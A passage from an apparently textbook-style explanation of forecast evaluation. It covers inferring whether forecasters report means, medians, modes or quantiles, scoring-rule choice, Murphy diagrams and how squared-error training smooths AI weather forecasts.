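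The change coincides with a well-known shift in policy, which makes the explanation more credible than it would be if the break had been chosen by searching the data. But inflation mostly rose in the years before Volcker's disinflation and mostly fell afterwards, so forecasters who were slow to adjust would have made the same errors, first too low and then too high. Within each period, these forecasters' recent errors should help predict their next ones. A forecaster with a stable asymmetric loss should fail only the test for zero average error, provided that uncertainty about inflation doesn't change much. An evaluator can check this by using past errors as instruments in each period separately, though this splits an already short record in two.

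## Whether people report the mean, the median or the mode

Many people may give the mode when asked for their best guess, but the methods for estimating quantiles and expectiles don't cover it. A forecasting record doesn't easily show that someone is reporting the mode, because the mode of a continuous quantity has no identification function for the evaluator to average. Asking forecasters for their probabilities as well makes this easier to detect, and controlling the probabilities in an experiment can help even more.

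### A shrinking window

Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, get around the problem with an approximation that improves as the record grows. A smooth density is level at its peak, so outcomes slightly above the mode are about as likely as outcomes slightly below it. If a forecaster reports modes, outcomes should therefore fall just above the forecast about as often as just below it, even if most of the large misses are on one side.

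To pick out the near misses, they weight each miss by a bell curve of width $\delta$:

$$V_\delta(x,y)=\frac{x-y}{\delta^3}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-y}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve. A miss several times larger than $\delta$ gets almost no weight. If the belief has density $f$, substituting $u=(x-y)/\delta$ gives

$$E\,V_\delta(x,Y)=\frac1\delta\int u\,\varphi(u)\,f(x-\delta u)\,du\approx -f'(x)$$

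for small $\delta$. The average of $V_\delta$ therefore measures the slope of the density at the forecast, which is zero at the peak.

For any fixed $\delta$, the test evaluates a slightly different summary, a smoothed version of the best guess in the builders' sweepstake. If the window is very wide, all misses count about equally and the test becomes the ordinary test for the mean. The window therefore has to shrink as forecasts accumulate, but slowly, because a narrow window leaves few outcomes to work with. Even at the fastest rate the method allows, halving the sampling error takes about 11 times as many forecasts, compared with four times as many for a mean.

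In simulations with 100 to 5,000 forecasts, the test wrongly rejected true mode forecasts between 4.7% and 9.7% of the time, against an intended 5%. It has little power against forecasts far out in a tail, where the density is nearly flat. It also ignores large misses by design, so a forecaster who is badly wrong about rare outcomes can still pass.

### Why the answer is a set

A forecaster might also report something between the mean, the median and the mode. Dimitriadis and colleagues allow for this by taking a weighted average of three identification functions: the miss itself for the mean, its sign for the median, and $V_\delta$ for the mode. They first put the three functions on a comparable scale, then apply nonnegative weights that sum to one. For each set of weights on a fine grid, they multiply the weighted average by the instruments and compute a statistic like $J$. With two instruments,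 they keep the weights if the statistic is below 5.99, the 5% critical value. The weights they keep form a 95% confidence set.

Often no single set of weights fits best, which rules out the simpler option of reporting the best-fitting weights with a standard error. As with quantiles and expectiles, we can't tell which measure a forecaster is reporting if their beliefs are symmetric or always have the same shape. For example, when the builder's log-standard deviation is always 1, the median is always 49% of the mean plus 51% of the mode, so reporting medians looks the same as reporting that weighted average. A method that Stock and Wright published in 2000 keeps the confidence set valid in such cases.

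If the set is large, the record can't be used to tell the measures apart. If it is empty, the forecasts aren't rational under any combination of the measures, given the instruments. A small set is ambiguous, because it can come from rational forecasts and a precise test, or from irrational forecasts that the test narrowly failed to reject. The ambiguity is most serious near the mode, where the test has the least power.

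### What people expect to earn

Three times a year, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks a sample of Americans, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" Dimitriadis and colleagues matched the answers with the earnings the same people reported in the next survey. This gave them 3,916 pairs of forecasts and outcomes from 2,628 people between 2015 and 2018. The table shows p-values for tests of whether the forecasts were rational, assuming that everyone reported the measure named at the top of each column.

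| Instruments | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant only | 0.008 | 0.401 | 0.737 |
| Constant and forecast | 0.014 | below 0.001 | 0.768 |
| Constant, forecast and income when asked | 0.031 | below 0.001 | 0.970 |
| Constant, forecast and whether the employer is the government | 0.064 | below 0.001 | 0.949 |
| Constant, forecast and recent job offers | 0.006 | below 0.001 | 0.913 |

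With a constant as the only instrument, the median passes the test, because overall about as many people earned less than they forecast as earned more. It fails decisively when the forecast is added as an instrument, because the share who earned less than they forecast depended on how much they expected to earn. The evidence against the mean is more modest for a sample of this size. With both instruments, the confidence set contains only the mode and combinations very close to it.

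The mode is a natural answer to this question. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and has a 10% chance of going down to half-time. The mode is $40,000 and the mean is $38,000. Many people would answer $40,000, but so would a colleague who faces the same risk and has never thought about it. The mode test can't distinguish the two, because it ignores the large errors that occur when someone's hours are cut. The survey result is therefore consistent both with people knowingly reporting the most likely outcome and with people overlooking the less likely ones.

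The mode test does reject some forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested the rule that tomorrow's exchange rate will equal today's, using 5,265 trading days. For the yen and the Australian dollar against the euro, the rule passed as a forecast of the mean but failed as a forecast of the median or the mode. For the US dollar, it passed as all three, so even 20 years of daily data may not show which measure a forecast is estimating.

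The survey results also differ by income. When Dimitriadis and colleagues split the sample into income thirds, only the mode and measures very close to it fitted the answers of the lowest third, while both the mean and the mode fitted those of the other two. Low earners may report modes while everyone else reports means, or everyone may report modes but only low earners' future income is skewed enough to distinguish the mode from the mean. Among low earners, only the mode fitted the answers of those who had recently received a job offer, and so might soon change jobs, while the mean also fitted the answers of the rest.

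No measure fitted the forecasts of low earners under 40, which suggests that they make systematic mistakes about their own pay. For low earners over 40, only the mode fitted. For high earners of any age, almost every measure fitted except those near the median. The result for young low earners needs some caution, because the three ways of splitting the sample produced 11 overlapping groups, each with up to a 5% chance of a false rejection. It isn't very surprising that no measure fitted one of them.

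### The Fed staff's growth forecasts

The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of economic growth gave nearly the opposite result. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested 192 forecasts made one quarter ahead between 1967 and 2015. When they compared the forecasts with the first or second published growth figure, the forecasts were consistent with the mean and measures close to it, but not with the median or the mode. When they used the latest revised figures, the forecasts were also consistent with the median.

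It would be unsurprising if the Fed's staff forecast the mean, since they use econometric models and almost all such models estimate means. But according to a 2019 paper by Reifschneider and Tulip, which Dimitriadis and colleagues cite, the staff's forecasts are "typically viewed as modal forecasts" inside the Fed. Forecasters may therefore misdescribe what they are estimating, especially if their numbers come partly from a model.

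This result is compatible with the earlier finding that similar forecasts behave like a quantile whose level rises with the forecast, from 0.37 at a forecast of −2% to 0.71 at 6%, but only if beliefs are skewed. If they were bell-shaped, the mean would always be the 0.5-quantile. When beliefs are skewed, frequent small misses on one side of the mean can balance rare large ones on the other. If growth comes in at or below a 6% forecast 71% of the time, the forecast can still be the mean, provided that the misses in the other 29% of cases are on average $0.71/0.29$, or 2.4, times as large. At a forecast of −2%, the shortfalls would have to be on average 1.7 times as large as the overshoots. Growth would then be skewed upwards in booms and downwards in slumps.

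That is possible, and an evaluator could check it by comparing the sizes of overpredictions and underpredictions when forecasts were high and when they were low. If the misses were about equally large, the moving quantile would be the better description, and the test would have failed to reject the mean only because it lacked power. The two analyses already agree that these forecasts are not medians when judged against early growth figures.

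### Point forecasts beside stated probabilities

An evaluator doesn't have to guess at skewness if a survey asks forecasters for their probabilities. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters and its counterpart at the European Central Bank collect and publish both point forecasts and probabilities (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). Each forecaster gives the probabilities as a histogram, dividing 100% among ranges of growth or inflation.

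A histogram puts limits on the mean, median and mode but doesn't fix them exactly, because it doesn't show how the probability is spread within each range. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for next year's growth.

| Growth | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 10% |
| 1 to 2% | 20% |
| 2 to 3% | 50% |
| 3 to 4% | 20% |

The mean must be between 1.8%, if all the probability is at the bottom of each range, and 2.8%, if it is all at the top. The median must be between 2% and 3%, since 30% of the probability is below that range and 20% is above it. The mode is also between 2% and 3% if the range with the most probability contains the most likely value. A point forecast of 2.5% could then be any of the three. A forecast of 1.9% could only be the mean, 2.9% could be the median or the mode, and 3.3% can't be any of them.

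Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, used bounds of this kind to compare point forecasts with histograms in the US survey. Most point forecasts of growth and inflation were close to the centre of the forecaster's own histogram. The rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the histogram's mean, median or mode.

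Asymmetric loss could explain such a gap. If the forecaster in the example spreads the probability evenly within each range, 3.3% is the 0.86-quantile. That is the best report for someone who minds forecasting growth too low about six times as much as forecasting it too high. An evaluator can use the histogram to estimate the quantile level from a single forecast. With several years of answers, the evaluator can also check whether the level stays the same, as it should if the forecaster's loss function does.

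The histogram may instead be the worse guide to what the forecaster believes. People may fill it in with round numbers, or copy last quarter's and change only the point forecast. Outcomes can help decide between these explanations. If the histogram is accurate and the forecaster shifts the point forecast on purpose, the histogram's mean should be right on average and the point forecast should be biased. If the histogram is out of date, the point forecast should be more accurate.

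The economist Michael Clements reported in 2010 that the US survey's point forecasts were more accurate than the means of its histograms, and that some forecasters didn't update their histograms when new information arrived. In 2014 he used the histograms to look for asymmetric loss among the inflation forecasters and found little evidence of it. This makes asymmetric loss a less likely explanation of the survey's biases, though it may still apply to some forecasters.

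### Distributions chosen by the experimenter

The income survey couldn't show whether all respondents reported modes or only the low earners did, because nobody knew how skewed each person's beliefs were. In a survey, the evaluator has to infer both what a person believes and which statistic they are reporting from the same numbers, and many combinations fit. An experimenter can avoid this problem by showing participants a distribution whose mean, median and mode are far apart, so that even one answer is informative. The experimenter can also keep the distribution fixed and change the question or the payment, which rules out a change in the odds as the reason for any change in the answers.

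Kröger and Pierrot (2019), in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, asked participants for their best guess of the next random draw from distributions they knew. Most answers were close to the mean, the median or the mode, and the mode accounted for the majority. The income survey also found the mode, using a completely different method.

Kröger and Pierrot attribute almost 60% of the forecasts in the experiment to a numerical value, such as the mean or the mode, and only 5% to a percentile. An evaluator can still work out which quantile of the distribution each answer is. But if few people choose their answers by percentile, the quantile level will change whenever the shape of the distribution does, and an evaluator who expects it to stay constant may mistake that change for an error.

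In a companion experiment, Kröger and Pierrot (2019, *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions*) tried four wordings. One group guessed the next draw, and another gave a single guess that should be as close as possible to the next six draws. The other two groups gave the mean or the median of the next six draws. Most answers to both "guess" questions were near the mode, though mentioning six draws made the mean and median more common. When the question named the mean or the median, answers moved towards it.

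Participants who were better with numbers, or had more experience, adjusted their answers more accurately. But numeracy didn't predict which measure people chose when they were only asked to guess the next draw. So the people who gave the mode weren't just those who couldn't calculate a mean, and they seem to have understood the request differently. Survey designers would therefore do better to name the measure they want, and to expect that some respondents will still have trouble computing it.

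People who are told how a process works may still misjudge the distribution of its outcomes. Suppose £100 is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 40% each year for ten years. Its average growth is 5% a year, so the mean final value is £163. But the most likely result is five good years and five bad ones, which leaves $100\times(1.5\times 0.6)^5$, or £59. This is both the median and the mode. *Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) reports paid experiments with processes of this kind. A large majority of participants either strongly underestimated the asymmetry or ignored it, and they placed the median and the mode too close to the centre.

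Someone who makes this mistake may try to report the median and say £163. An experimenter who assumes that participants understand the distribution would conclude from that answer that they report means. It is therefore safer to show participants the probabilities of the final outcomes, or to ask about those probabilities separately, than to describe only the process that generates the outcomes.

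### Changing the penalty

If an experimenter pays people according to a known rule, that rule determines which answer is best. *Mean, Median and Mode from a Decision Perspective* (Holt and Scariano, 2009) illustrates this with a classroom exercise in which a consultant predicts how many passengers will fail to turn up for a flight. The probabilities of one to six absences are 35%, 20%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%, so the mode is 1, the median 2 and the mean 3. The table gives the consultant's expected fee under three contracts.

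| Prediction | $200, plus $600 for an exact hit | $800, minus $50 per seat of error | $1,000, minus $30 times the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $410 | $700 | $763 |
| 2 | $320 | $715 | $853 |
| 3 | $230 | $710 | $883 |
| 4 | $260 | $700 | $853 |
| 5 | $260 | $680 | $763 |
| 6 | $320 | $650 | $613 |

Each contract makes a different prediction best, but the incentives differ greatly in strength. Missing the best answer by one costs at least $90 under the first contract, $30 under the third and as little as $5 under the second. If a participant on the second contract answers 3, that is only weak evidence that they prefer the mean, because the median would have earned them less than 1% more. An experimenter who wants to learn people's targets from their answers should choose distributions and payments that make wrong answers earn clearly less.

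In 1964, Peterson and Miller tested how people make predictions under different penalties for errors. With suitable incentives, participants predicted the mode and the median accurately but had difficulty with the mean, according to a summary by Dimitriadis and colleagues. This makes sense, since finding the mode only requires identifying the most common outcome, while the mean depends on the size and probability of every outcome. A forecaster who misses the mean when scored by squared error may therefore be trying to estimate it but calculating it badly.

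In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2019) elicited different quantiles in a laboratory by varying the penalties for guessing too high and too low. An experimenter could similarly ask the builder for three predictions about the same job. If the penalty for each week too low is a third of the penalty for each week too high, the best answer is the 0.25-quantile, 5.1 weeks. If the penalties are equal, it is 10 weeks, and if the penalty for guessing too low is three times as large, it is 19.6 weeks. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the builder is. If the builder answers 10 weeks every time, the penalties had no effect, perhaps because the builder ignored them or didn't understand them.

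A large enough change in the penalties would also show which forecasters subtract half a point out of habit, because their answers should stay the same.

### Aiming with skewed errors

People also make point predictions when they move. Someone who aims at a target while a machine adds random errors has to predict those errors to compensate for them. Experimenters don't need to explain what a mean or a mode is, and each participant can make hundreds of attempts.

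In 2004 Körding and Wolpert used this idea to infer the loss function behind pointing movements. They added errors from a skewed distribution and varied how skewed it was. Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks with Different Noise*, repeated the method with 24 people who moved a cursor by tensing the muscles of their forearms. A share $1-\rho$ of the errors centred on $-G$ and the remaining share $\rho$ on $G(1/\rho-1)$, so the average error was

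$$-(1-\rho)G+\rho\,G\left(\tfrac1\rho-1\right)=0$$

for every value of $\rho$. With $G$ at 2.1 cm and $\rho$ at 0.2, four-fifths of the errors centred 2.1 cm to one side of the intended position and one-fifth centred 8.5 cm to the other.

A person who minimises squared error should ignore changes in $\rho$, because they don't affect the mean. A person who wants as many exact hits as possible should shift by about 2.1 cm when $\rho$ is 0.2, so that the larger cluster of errors lands on the target. The best shift for absolute error is in between. The experimenter can work out which loss people act on by recording how far they shift at each value of $\rho$.

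Körding and Wolpert found that people behaved as if the penalty for a miss grew roughly as its size to the power 1.7, which puts their aim between the median and the mean. But a penalty curve that rises for small misses and levels off for large ones fitted about as well, and the errors in the experiment weren't large enough to distinguish the two.

Sensinger and colleagues could better distinguish the power curve from the levelling-off curve because muscle control is much less precise, so their participants made far larger errors. The power curve fitted again, with an exponent of 1.69, close to the value from the earlier experiment. The levelling-off curve fitted only when its width was increased from about 2 cm to 17 cm, which meant that it flattened at much larger errors than the earlier experiment had implied.

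Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning*, changed the feedback instead of the errors. Ninety people each made 500 reaches towards a target without seeing their hand, while a computer shifted the cursor sideways by a random amount drawn from a skewed distribution. Compensating by 5.4 mm would minimise squared error, while compensating by 10.7 mm, which is close to the mode, would produce the most hits.

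Two groups faced the same distribution of shifts and had the same instruction, "hit the target". One group saw where the cursor ended up after each reach, and on average compensated by about the amount that minimises squared error. The other group learned only whether they had hit the target, and received a pleasant sound and two Canadian cents for each hit. Their average compensation had a confidence interval of 7.1 to 10.8 mm, which is clearly above 5.4 mm and compatible with maximising hits, though they may have compensated somewhat too little.

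The difference comes partly from the information people had, not only from what they wanted. Participants who were told only whether they hit the target never saw the size of a miss, so they had no direct way to learn the mean shift. A third group saw the cursor and was paid only for hits. These participants had the information to aim for either optimum, yet they behaved just like the people who received no reward and kept missing the target more often than necessary.

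An earlier experiment by Cashaback and colleagues, in which 30 people each made 2,000 reaches, gave the same result. The estimated exponent was 1.99, almost exactly squared error, and adding a reward for hits made no detectable difference. Paying people for one target therefore doesn't guarantee that they will pursue it if they can see another kind of error on every attempt. Two cents is a small reward, though, and rewards do sometimes determine where people aim. In studies by Trommershäuser and colleagues, people made fast reaches towards a rewarding area that overlapped a penalty area. They could see their hand throughout, and they learned to aim where they would earn the most.

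## Choosing a score after inferring the target

An evaluator who has worked out what a forecaster was probably estimating still has to choose a score. By then the evaluator has usually seen the outcomes, and a score chosen after seeing them can unintentionally overstate the forecaster's skill.

The evaluator should first check whether the forecaster was told which functional to report. If so, the evaluator should use a score that is consistent for that functional. If not, the evaluator can split the record in two, infer the target from the first part, and score the second part with a function consistent for that target. The evaluator should then repeat the scoring for every other target that could not be rejected using the first part, and report whether the conclusion changes.

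Suppose a shop has forecast its coat sales for 400 weeks. Sales were at or below the forecast in 140 of the first 200 weeks, and the proportion was about the same in busy and slow weeks. The shop therefore seems to be reporting the 0.7-quantile, with a 95% confidence interval for the level from 0.64 to 0.76. The evaluator scores the forecasts for the other 200 weeks as 0.7-quantiles, then repeats the scoring at levels 0.64 and 0.76.

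### Splitting the record

If the evaluator used all 400 weeks for both jobs, the forecasts would look unbiased whatever the shop was trying to do. To see why, add a constant $c$ to every forecast. The average quantile score then changes with $c$ at the rate

$$(\text{share of outcomes at or below } x+c)-\alpha.$$

If an evaluator sets $\alpha$ equal to the observed share, this rate is zero at $c=0$. Because the average score is convex in $c$, no constant correction could have improved it on those data. The evaluator has therefore treated any overall bias in the forecasts as part of the target.

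Some of that bias may be luck. When a forecaster reports true medians, there is a 12% chance that at least 14 of 20 outcomes fall on the same side of the forecasts. An evaluator who relabels the forecasts as 0.7-quantiles or 0.3-quantiles keeps that bad luck from affecting the grade. Relabeling can also hide drift. If sales were at or below the forecast in 80% of the first 200 weeks and 60% of the last 200, the forecaster would look perfectly calibrated for the 0.7-quantile over the whole record. An evaluator who inferred a level of 0.80 from the first half would find a rate 0.20 lower in the second half, a difference of more than four standard errors.

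The more targets the evaluator tries, the more the score overstates the forecaster's skill. Fissler and Ziegel recommend fixing the scoring function before inspecting the data, so that nobody can manipulate the ranking afterwards. Splitting the record in two makes this possible for the second part, as long as the evaluator doesn't look at that part until the target is settled.

Splitting a record of 20 annual forecasts leaves ten in each half, which is hardly enough to estimate anything. The evaluator can use each half to choose the target for the other and average the two results, though this works less well if errors in the two halves are related. Splitting also doesn't expose a stable mistake, such as adding the same amount to every forecast.

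### Comparing forecasters with different targets

Suppose the shop's owner also has software that forecasts mean sales. Both sets of errors follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 20 coats for the shop and 18 for the software, so the software is better informed. The table shows the long-run average quantile score at several levels. For the last column, the evaluator has converted the software's means into the quantile at each level by adding the right number of standard deviations, which comes to 9.4 coats at the 0.7 level.

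| Level used for scoring | Shop | Software, as issued | Software, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.05 | 7.18 | 7.18 |
| 0.64 | 7.58 | 7.18 | 6.73 |
| 0.70 | 6.95 | 7.18 | 6.26 |
| 0.76 | 6.32 | 7.18 | 5.60 |

Without the conversion, the software scores better at the 0.64 level and the shop scores better at 0.70. The evaluator can't rule out either level from the first 200 weeks, so they should report that the ranking depends on the target. With only 200 weeks left for scoring, chance could also easily reverse a gap as small as 0.23. After the conversion, the software scores better at every level.

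Grading each forecaster on its own target and comparing the results can reward an easier target rather than greater skill, because quantile scores fall as the level moves away from one-half. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the best possible average score is 7.98 at the median, 6.95 at the 0.7-quantile and 3.51 at the 0.9-quantile. Graded this way, the shop would get 6.95 and the software 7.18, so the shop would win again despite being less informed.

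The conversion works here because the software's errors have a known shape and a constant spread that the evaluator can estimate from the first half of the record. In general, a median doesn't determine a mean. The builder's median of 10 weeks could correspond to a mean of 16.5 or 11.3 weeks, depending on how predictable the job was, so the evaluator needs to know how uncertain the builder was about each job.

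Knowing several quantiles helps to narrow down the mean, but can still leave a wide range. Suppose the builder gives quartiles of 5.1, 10 and 19.6 weeks, and everybody agrees that the job can't take more than two years. The mean could be anywhere from 8.7 weeks, if each quarter of the probability sits at the bottom of its range, to 34.7 weeks, if each sits at the top. Without an upper limit on the duration, the mean could be any number above 8.7 weeks. Eyting and Schmidt add that neither quantiles nor interval probabilities limit the mode without further assumptions.

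### When scores for the same target disagree

Many scores are consistent for the same target, and they may rank two forecasters differently. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (2019), Patton shows that all of them give the same ranking if one forecaster has all the other's information, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

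In one of his examples, the outcome is the sum of three parts. An everyday shift adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, a crisis with a 5% probability subtracts 5, and the rest is noise with a variance of 1. One forecaster learns the everyday shift in advance, and the other learns whether there will be a crisis. Both report the correct mean given what they know. The table gives their expected scores under squared error and two members of an exponential family of Bregman functions, with $\phi(y)=2e^{ay}/a^2$.

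| Score | Forecaster who knows the everyday shift | Forecaster who knows about crises |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| $a=0.5$, more weight on high values | 1.79 | 2.12 |
| $a=-0.5$, more weight on low values | 5.72 | 3.46 |

A reader who mainly fears very low outcomes should prefer the crisis forecaster, but one who cares more about high outcomes should not. Neither forecaster has made a mistake, so which one is better depends on the outcomes the reader cares about.

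Exceptions are rare. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) describes one for forecasts of shares that add up to 100%, such as parties' shares of the vote. There are several ways to define the average of such shares. Under one definition, all consistent scores rank any two forecasters the same way, but the evaluator still has to choose the definition.

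### Murphy diagrams

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, found a way to look at all the consistent scores at once. Suppose a firm buys a machine whenever the forecast of its revenue, $x$, is above its price, $\theta$. If the revenue turns out to be $y$, the firm's loss compared with someone who knew $y$ in advance is

$$S_\theta(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lvert y-\theta\rvert & \text{if } \theta \text{ lies between } x \text{ and } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

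For example, if the forecast is £16,000 and the revenue is £10,000, the firm loses £2,000 on a machine that costs £12,000 and £5,000 on one that costs £15,000. It loses nothing if the price is below £10,000, because the revenue exceeds the price, or above £16,000, because the firm doesn't buy.

Under mild conditions, every consistent score for the mean is a weighted sum of these simple losses,

$$S(x,y)=\int S_\theta(x,y)\,dH(\theta),$$

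where $H$ gives each price a weight that can't be negative. For a smooth Bregman function, the weight is $\phi''(\theta)$. Squared error gives every price a weight of 2. In thousands of pounds, the example gives

$$2\int_{10}^{16}(\theta-10)\,d\theta=36=(16-10)^2.$$

The score economists use for volatility, $y/x-\log(y/x)-1$, has a weight of $1/\theta^2$, so mistakes about cheap machines count most. The choice of a consistent score for the mean therefore determines how much each decision counts.

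Quantiles have a similar representation. The shop can decide about each coat separately, ordering the twentieth, for example, only if it forecasts sales of at least 20. Each unsold coat costs $1-\alpha$ and each lost sale costs $\alpha$. The sum of these costs is the ordinary quantile score. Other consistent scores give some coats more weight than others.

A *Murphy diagram* plots the average of $S_\theta$ against $\theta$ for each forecaster. It is named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams for yes-or-no events. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well on every consistent score, and Ehm and colleagues say that it *dominates*. If the curves cross, each forecaster does better on some consistent scores. For an actual record, the evaluator needs to check only finitely many thresholds, because the curves can change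 direction or jump only at the forecasts and outcomes.

The diagram sometimes gives a clear answer. Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting the 0.9-quantile of wind speed at an American wind farm, using 5,136 hourly forecasts. Both had nearly the right frequency, with 89.7% of outcomes below the first method's forecasts and 90.9% below the second's. But the first method's forecasts averaged 9.2 metres per second and the second's 9.7, so the first gave tighter upper limits that held almost as often. The diagram also favoured the first method, which shows that matching the target's frequency is not enough to establish skill.

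The curves often cross. In a comparison of inflation forecasts over 129 quarters, professional forecasters did better at low thresholds and consumers in a University of Michigan survey did better at high ones, but the confidence bands included zero throughout, so neither difference was statistically significant. Patton found a similar reversal in a slightly longer record, also without statistical significance. Dominance is even harder to find in small samples. In an artificial dataset of ten forecasters, each with probabilities for 21 events, one forecaster beat the other on every consistent score in only 3 of the 45 pairs.

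Bands drawn for one threshold at a time will exclude zero somewhere by chance if there are enough thresholds. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2020) develops tests for comparisons across a range of scores. An evaluator also needs a separate diagram for each possible target, since the diagram for the median doesn't show how the forecasts compare as means or 0.7-quantiles.

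### Skill and usefulness

A forecaster can estimate its own target very well and still be of little use to someone who needs a different number. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished how well forecasts match the forecaster's judgement, how well they match outcomes, and how much they benefit the people who use them. He called the first consistency, a word that has a different meaning when applied to scores. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used his categories in their own evaluation but could not assess consistency. Outsiders see the forecast but not the judgement behind it, so they may have to infer the target.

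A dispute about monkeypox shows that a skilful forecast can be of little use if it reports a different quantity from the one its reader needs. In 2022, 203 users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted how many infections there would be that year. The site combined their distributions and displayed the median, about 248,000, as the "community prediction". The blog post *Metaculus and medians* objected that anyone planning a response needs the mean, since a small chance of a huge outbreak may account for most of the expected harm. The post calculated a mean of about 1.73 million from the same distribution, which also gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections. The median wasn't a mistake, but a reader who took it for the expected number would have prepared for an outbreak one-seventh the size of the mean.

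The post also gives a good argument for medians. If 4% of users predicted 100 times as many infections as everyone else, the mean would be about five times what the other 96% predicted, but the median would hardly move. And for some questions, such as when a food delivery will arrive, readers want the median.

The estimate that the mean was seven times the median is also uncertain, because that calculation stopped at the 95th percentile. Following the distribution to the 99th percentile gives a mean of 4.7 million, or 19 times the median, and a lognormal curve fitted to the median and the 10% figure gives 3.8 million. The mean depends mostly on the extreme tail, but users entered their predictions by setting a median and two quartiles and may never have thought about the tail. Displaying the mean beside the median would have warned readers that the two differ, but to get a reliable mean,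 the site would have had to ask users for one and score it.

### Should an inferred target count?

Suppose the shop's owner had asked for mean sales. The shop's average squared error is 510 and the software's is 324. Of the 186 difference, 110 arises because the shop reports a 0.7-quantile, which is 10.5 coats above the mean, and 76 because the shop has poorer information. The evaluator has to decide whether to count the 110.

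If the owner clearly asked for the mean, the score should penalise the shop for forecasting something else. Following the instruction was part of the job, and an owner who relied on the forecasts had 10.5 surplus coats in an average week, however skilfully the shop chose its quantile. Excusing the difference would also create bad incentives. A builder who wins contracts by always quoting the 0.2-quantile would receive top marks as a 0.2-quantile forecaster. Anyone who knew that the evaluator would infer the target could bias forecasts in their own favour without lowering their grade, as long as the bias was consistent.

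If the owner only said "forecast our sales", marking the shop down for the 110 would penalize it for missing a target nobody had specified. Schmidt and colleagues argue that estimating the functional lets people interpret forecasts properly, compare them with others and give model developers useful feedback. However, their method assumes that the forecasts are optimal for some functional, so a score based on it can treat a forecaster's mistakes as a deliberate choice of target.

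A clear directive should decide the official grade, but the score for the inferred target is still worth computing. Subtracting 10.5 coats from every forecast would correct for the wrong summary, but no fixed adjustment could supply the missing information. An owner deciding whether to replace the shop's forecaster should care mostly about the 76.

### Asking so that the target is clear

The evaluator can avoid most of this trouble by specifying what is wanted when requesting the forecast. Gneiting would accept either announcing the score or naming the functional. Patton argues that only the exact score is enough, because people with imperfect models need to know which mistakes matter. In his example, the outcome is the square of a predictor plus noise, but the forecaster fits a straight line. If the predictor has a mean and variance of 1, the best line has a slope of 2 under squared error.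 Under two other scores that are also consistent for the mean, the best slopes are 1 and 4, so a forecaster asked only for the mean wouldn't know which line to use.

Ehm and colleagues agree that organisers should disclose the score when they reward forecasters, as the competition website Kaggle routinely does. But a national weather service has many users with different costs, and no single score represents them all. The service can name the functional and use Murphy diagrams to show which users benefit from which forecast. If an organisation knows what its own errors cost, Fissler and Ziegel advise it to use those costs as the score.

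Asking for a whole distribution lets each reader calculate a mean, a median or a cautious quantile, but different scores can still rank the same forecasts differently. In one of Patton's simulations of daily stock returns, a bell curve fitted to the previous 100 days' returns did better than the raw distribution of those returns when the score weighted all returns equally, but worse when the score put most of the weight on large losses.

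Asking for several quantiles is a compromise between asking for one number and asking for a whole distribution. Eyting and Schmidt do this without mentioning quantiles or probabilities. They ask for three predictions and vary the penalties for guessing too low and too high, so that the best answers are the 0.25-quantile, the median and the 0.75-quantile. Better answers raise the chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the amount paid, because people who dislike risk would otherwise have a reason to spread their answers too widely.

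In the main experiment, 282 people estimated quantities such as the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature in Frankfurt. About half gave three point predictions, and the others gave probabilities for four preset intervals. Neither method was more accurate on every task. Point predictions were less accurate for the dots, perhaps because the intervals gave the other group a hint. After a strong clue, accuracy improved more for point predictions than for interval probabilities. Point predictions were also more consistent with participants' later decisions about whether to buy a claim whose payout depended on the quantity.

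In a separate experiment, 45 people saw 225 dots and gave probabilities for intervals, which were 50 dots higher for some people than for others. The higher intervals raised the mean of people's stated distributions by about 40 dots. Point predictions avoid such hints because the question contains no numbers to copy. People also gave them 25% faster at the first attempt, though this may be partly because they gave three answers instead of four.

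## How training and decoding determine the number a model gives

There is better evidence of what a trained model is estimating than there is for most people's forecasts. The model's developers chose a loss function for training and a procedure for producing the output, and an evaluator who knows both can often work out what the model estimates before looking at its forecasts.

### Weather models that forecast averages

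In 2023 several AI weather models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, matched the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts up to ten days ahead. They learn from decades of past weather, typically by minimising squared error across the map. The mean minimises expected squared error, so the forecast of a model trained this way approaches the average of all the ways the weather could develop from its starting point. If a storm might hit either of two towns, the average forecast shows a weaker storm over both.

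Meteorologists call the incentive a "double penalty". A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place pays once for the storm it missed and again for the one that never came, while a forecast with no storm pays only once. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much smoothing is optimal. Suppose the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the forecast has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. If both average zero, the expected squared error is

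$$E(X-Y)^2=\sigma^2+1-2\rho\sigma,$$

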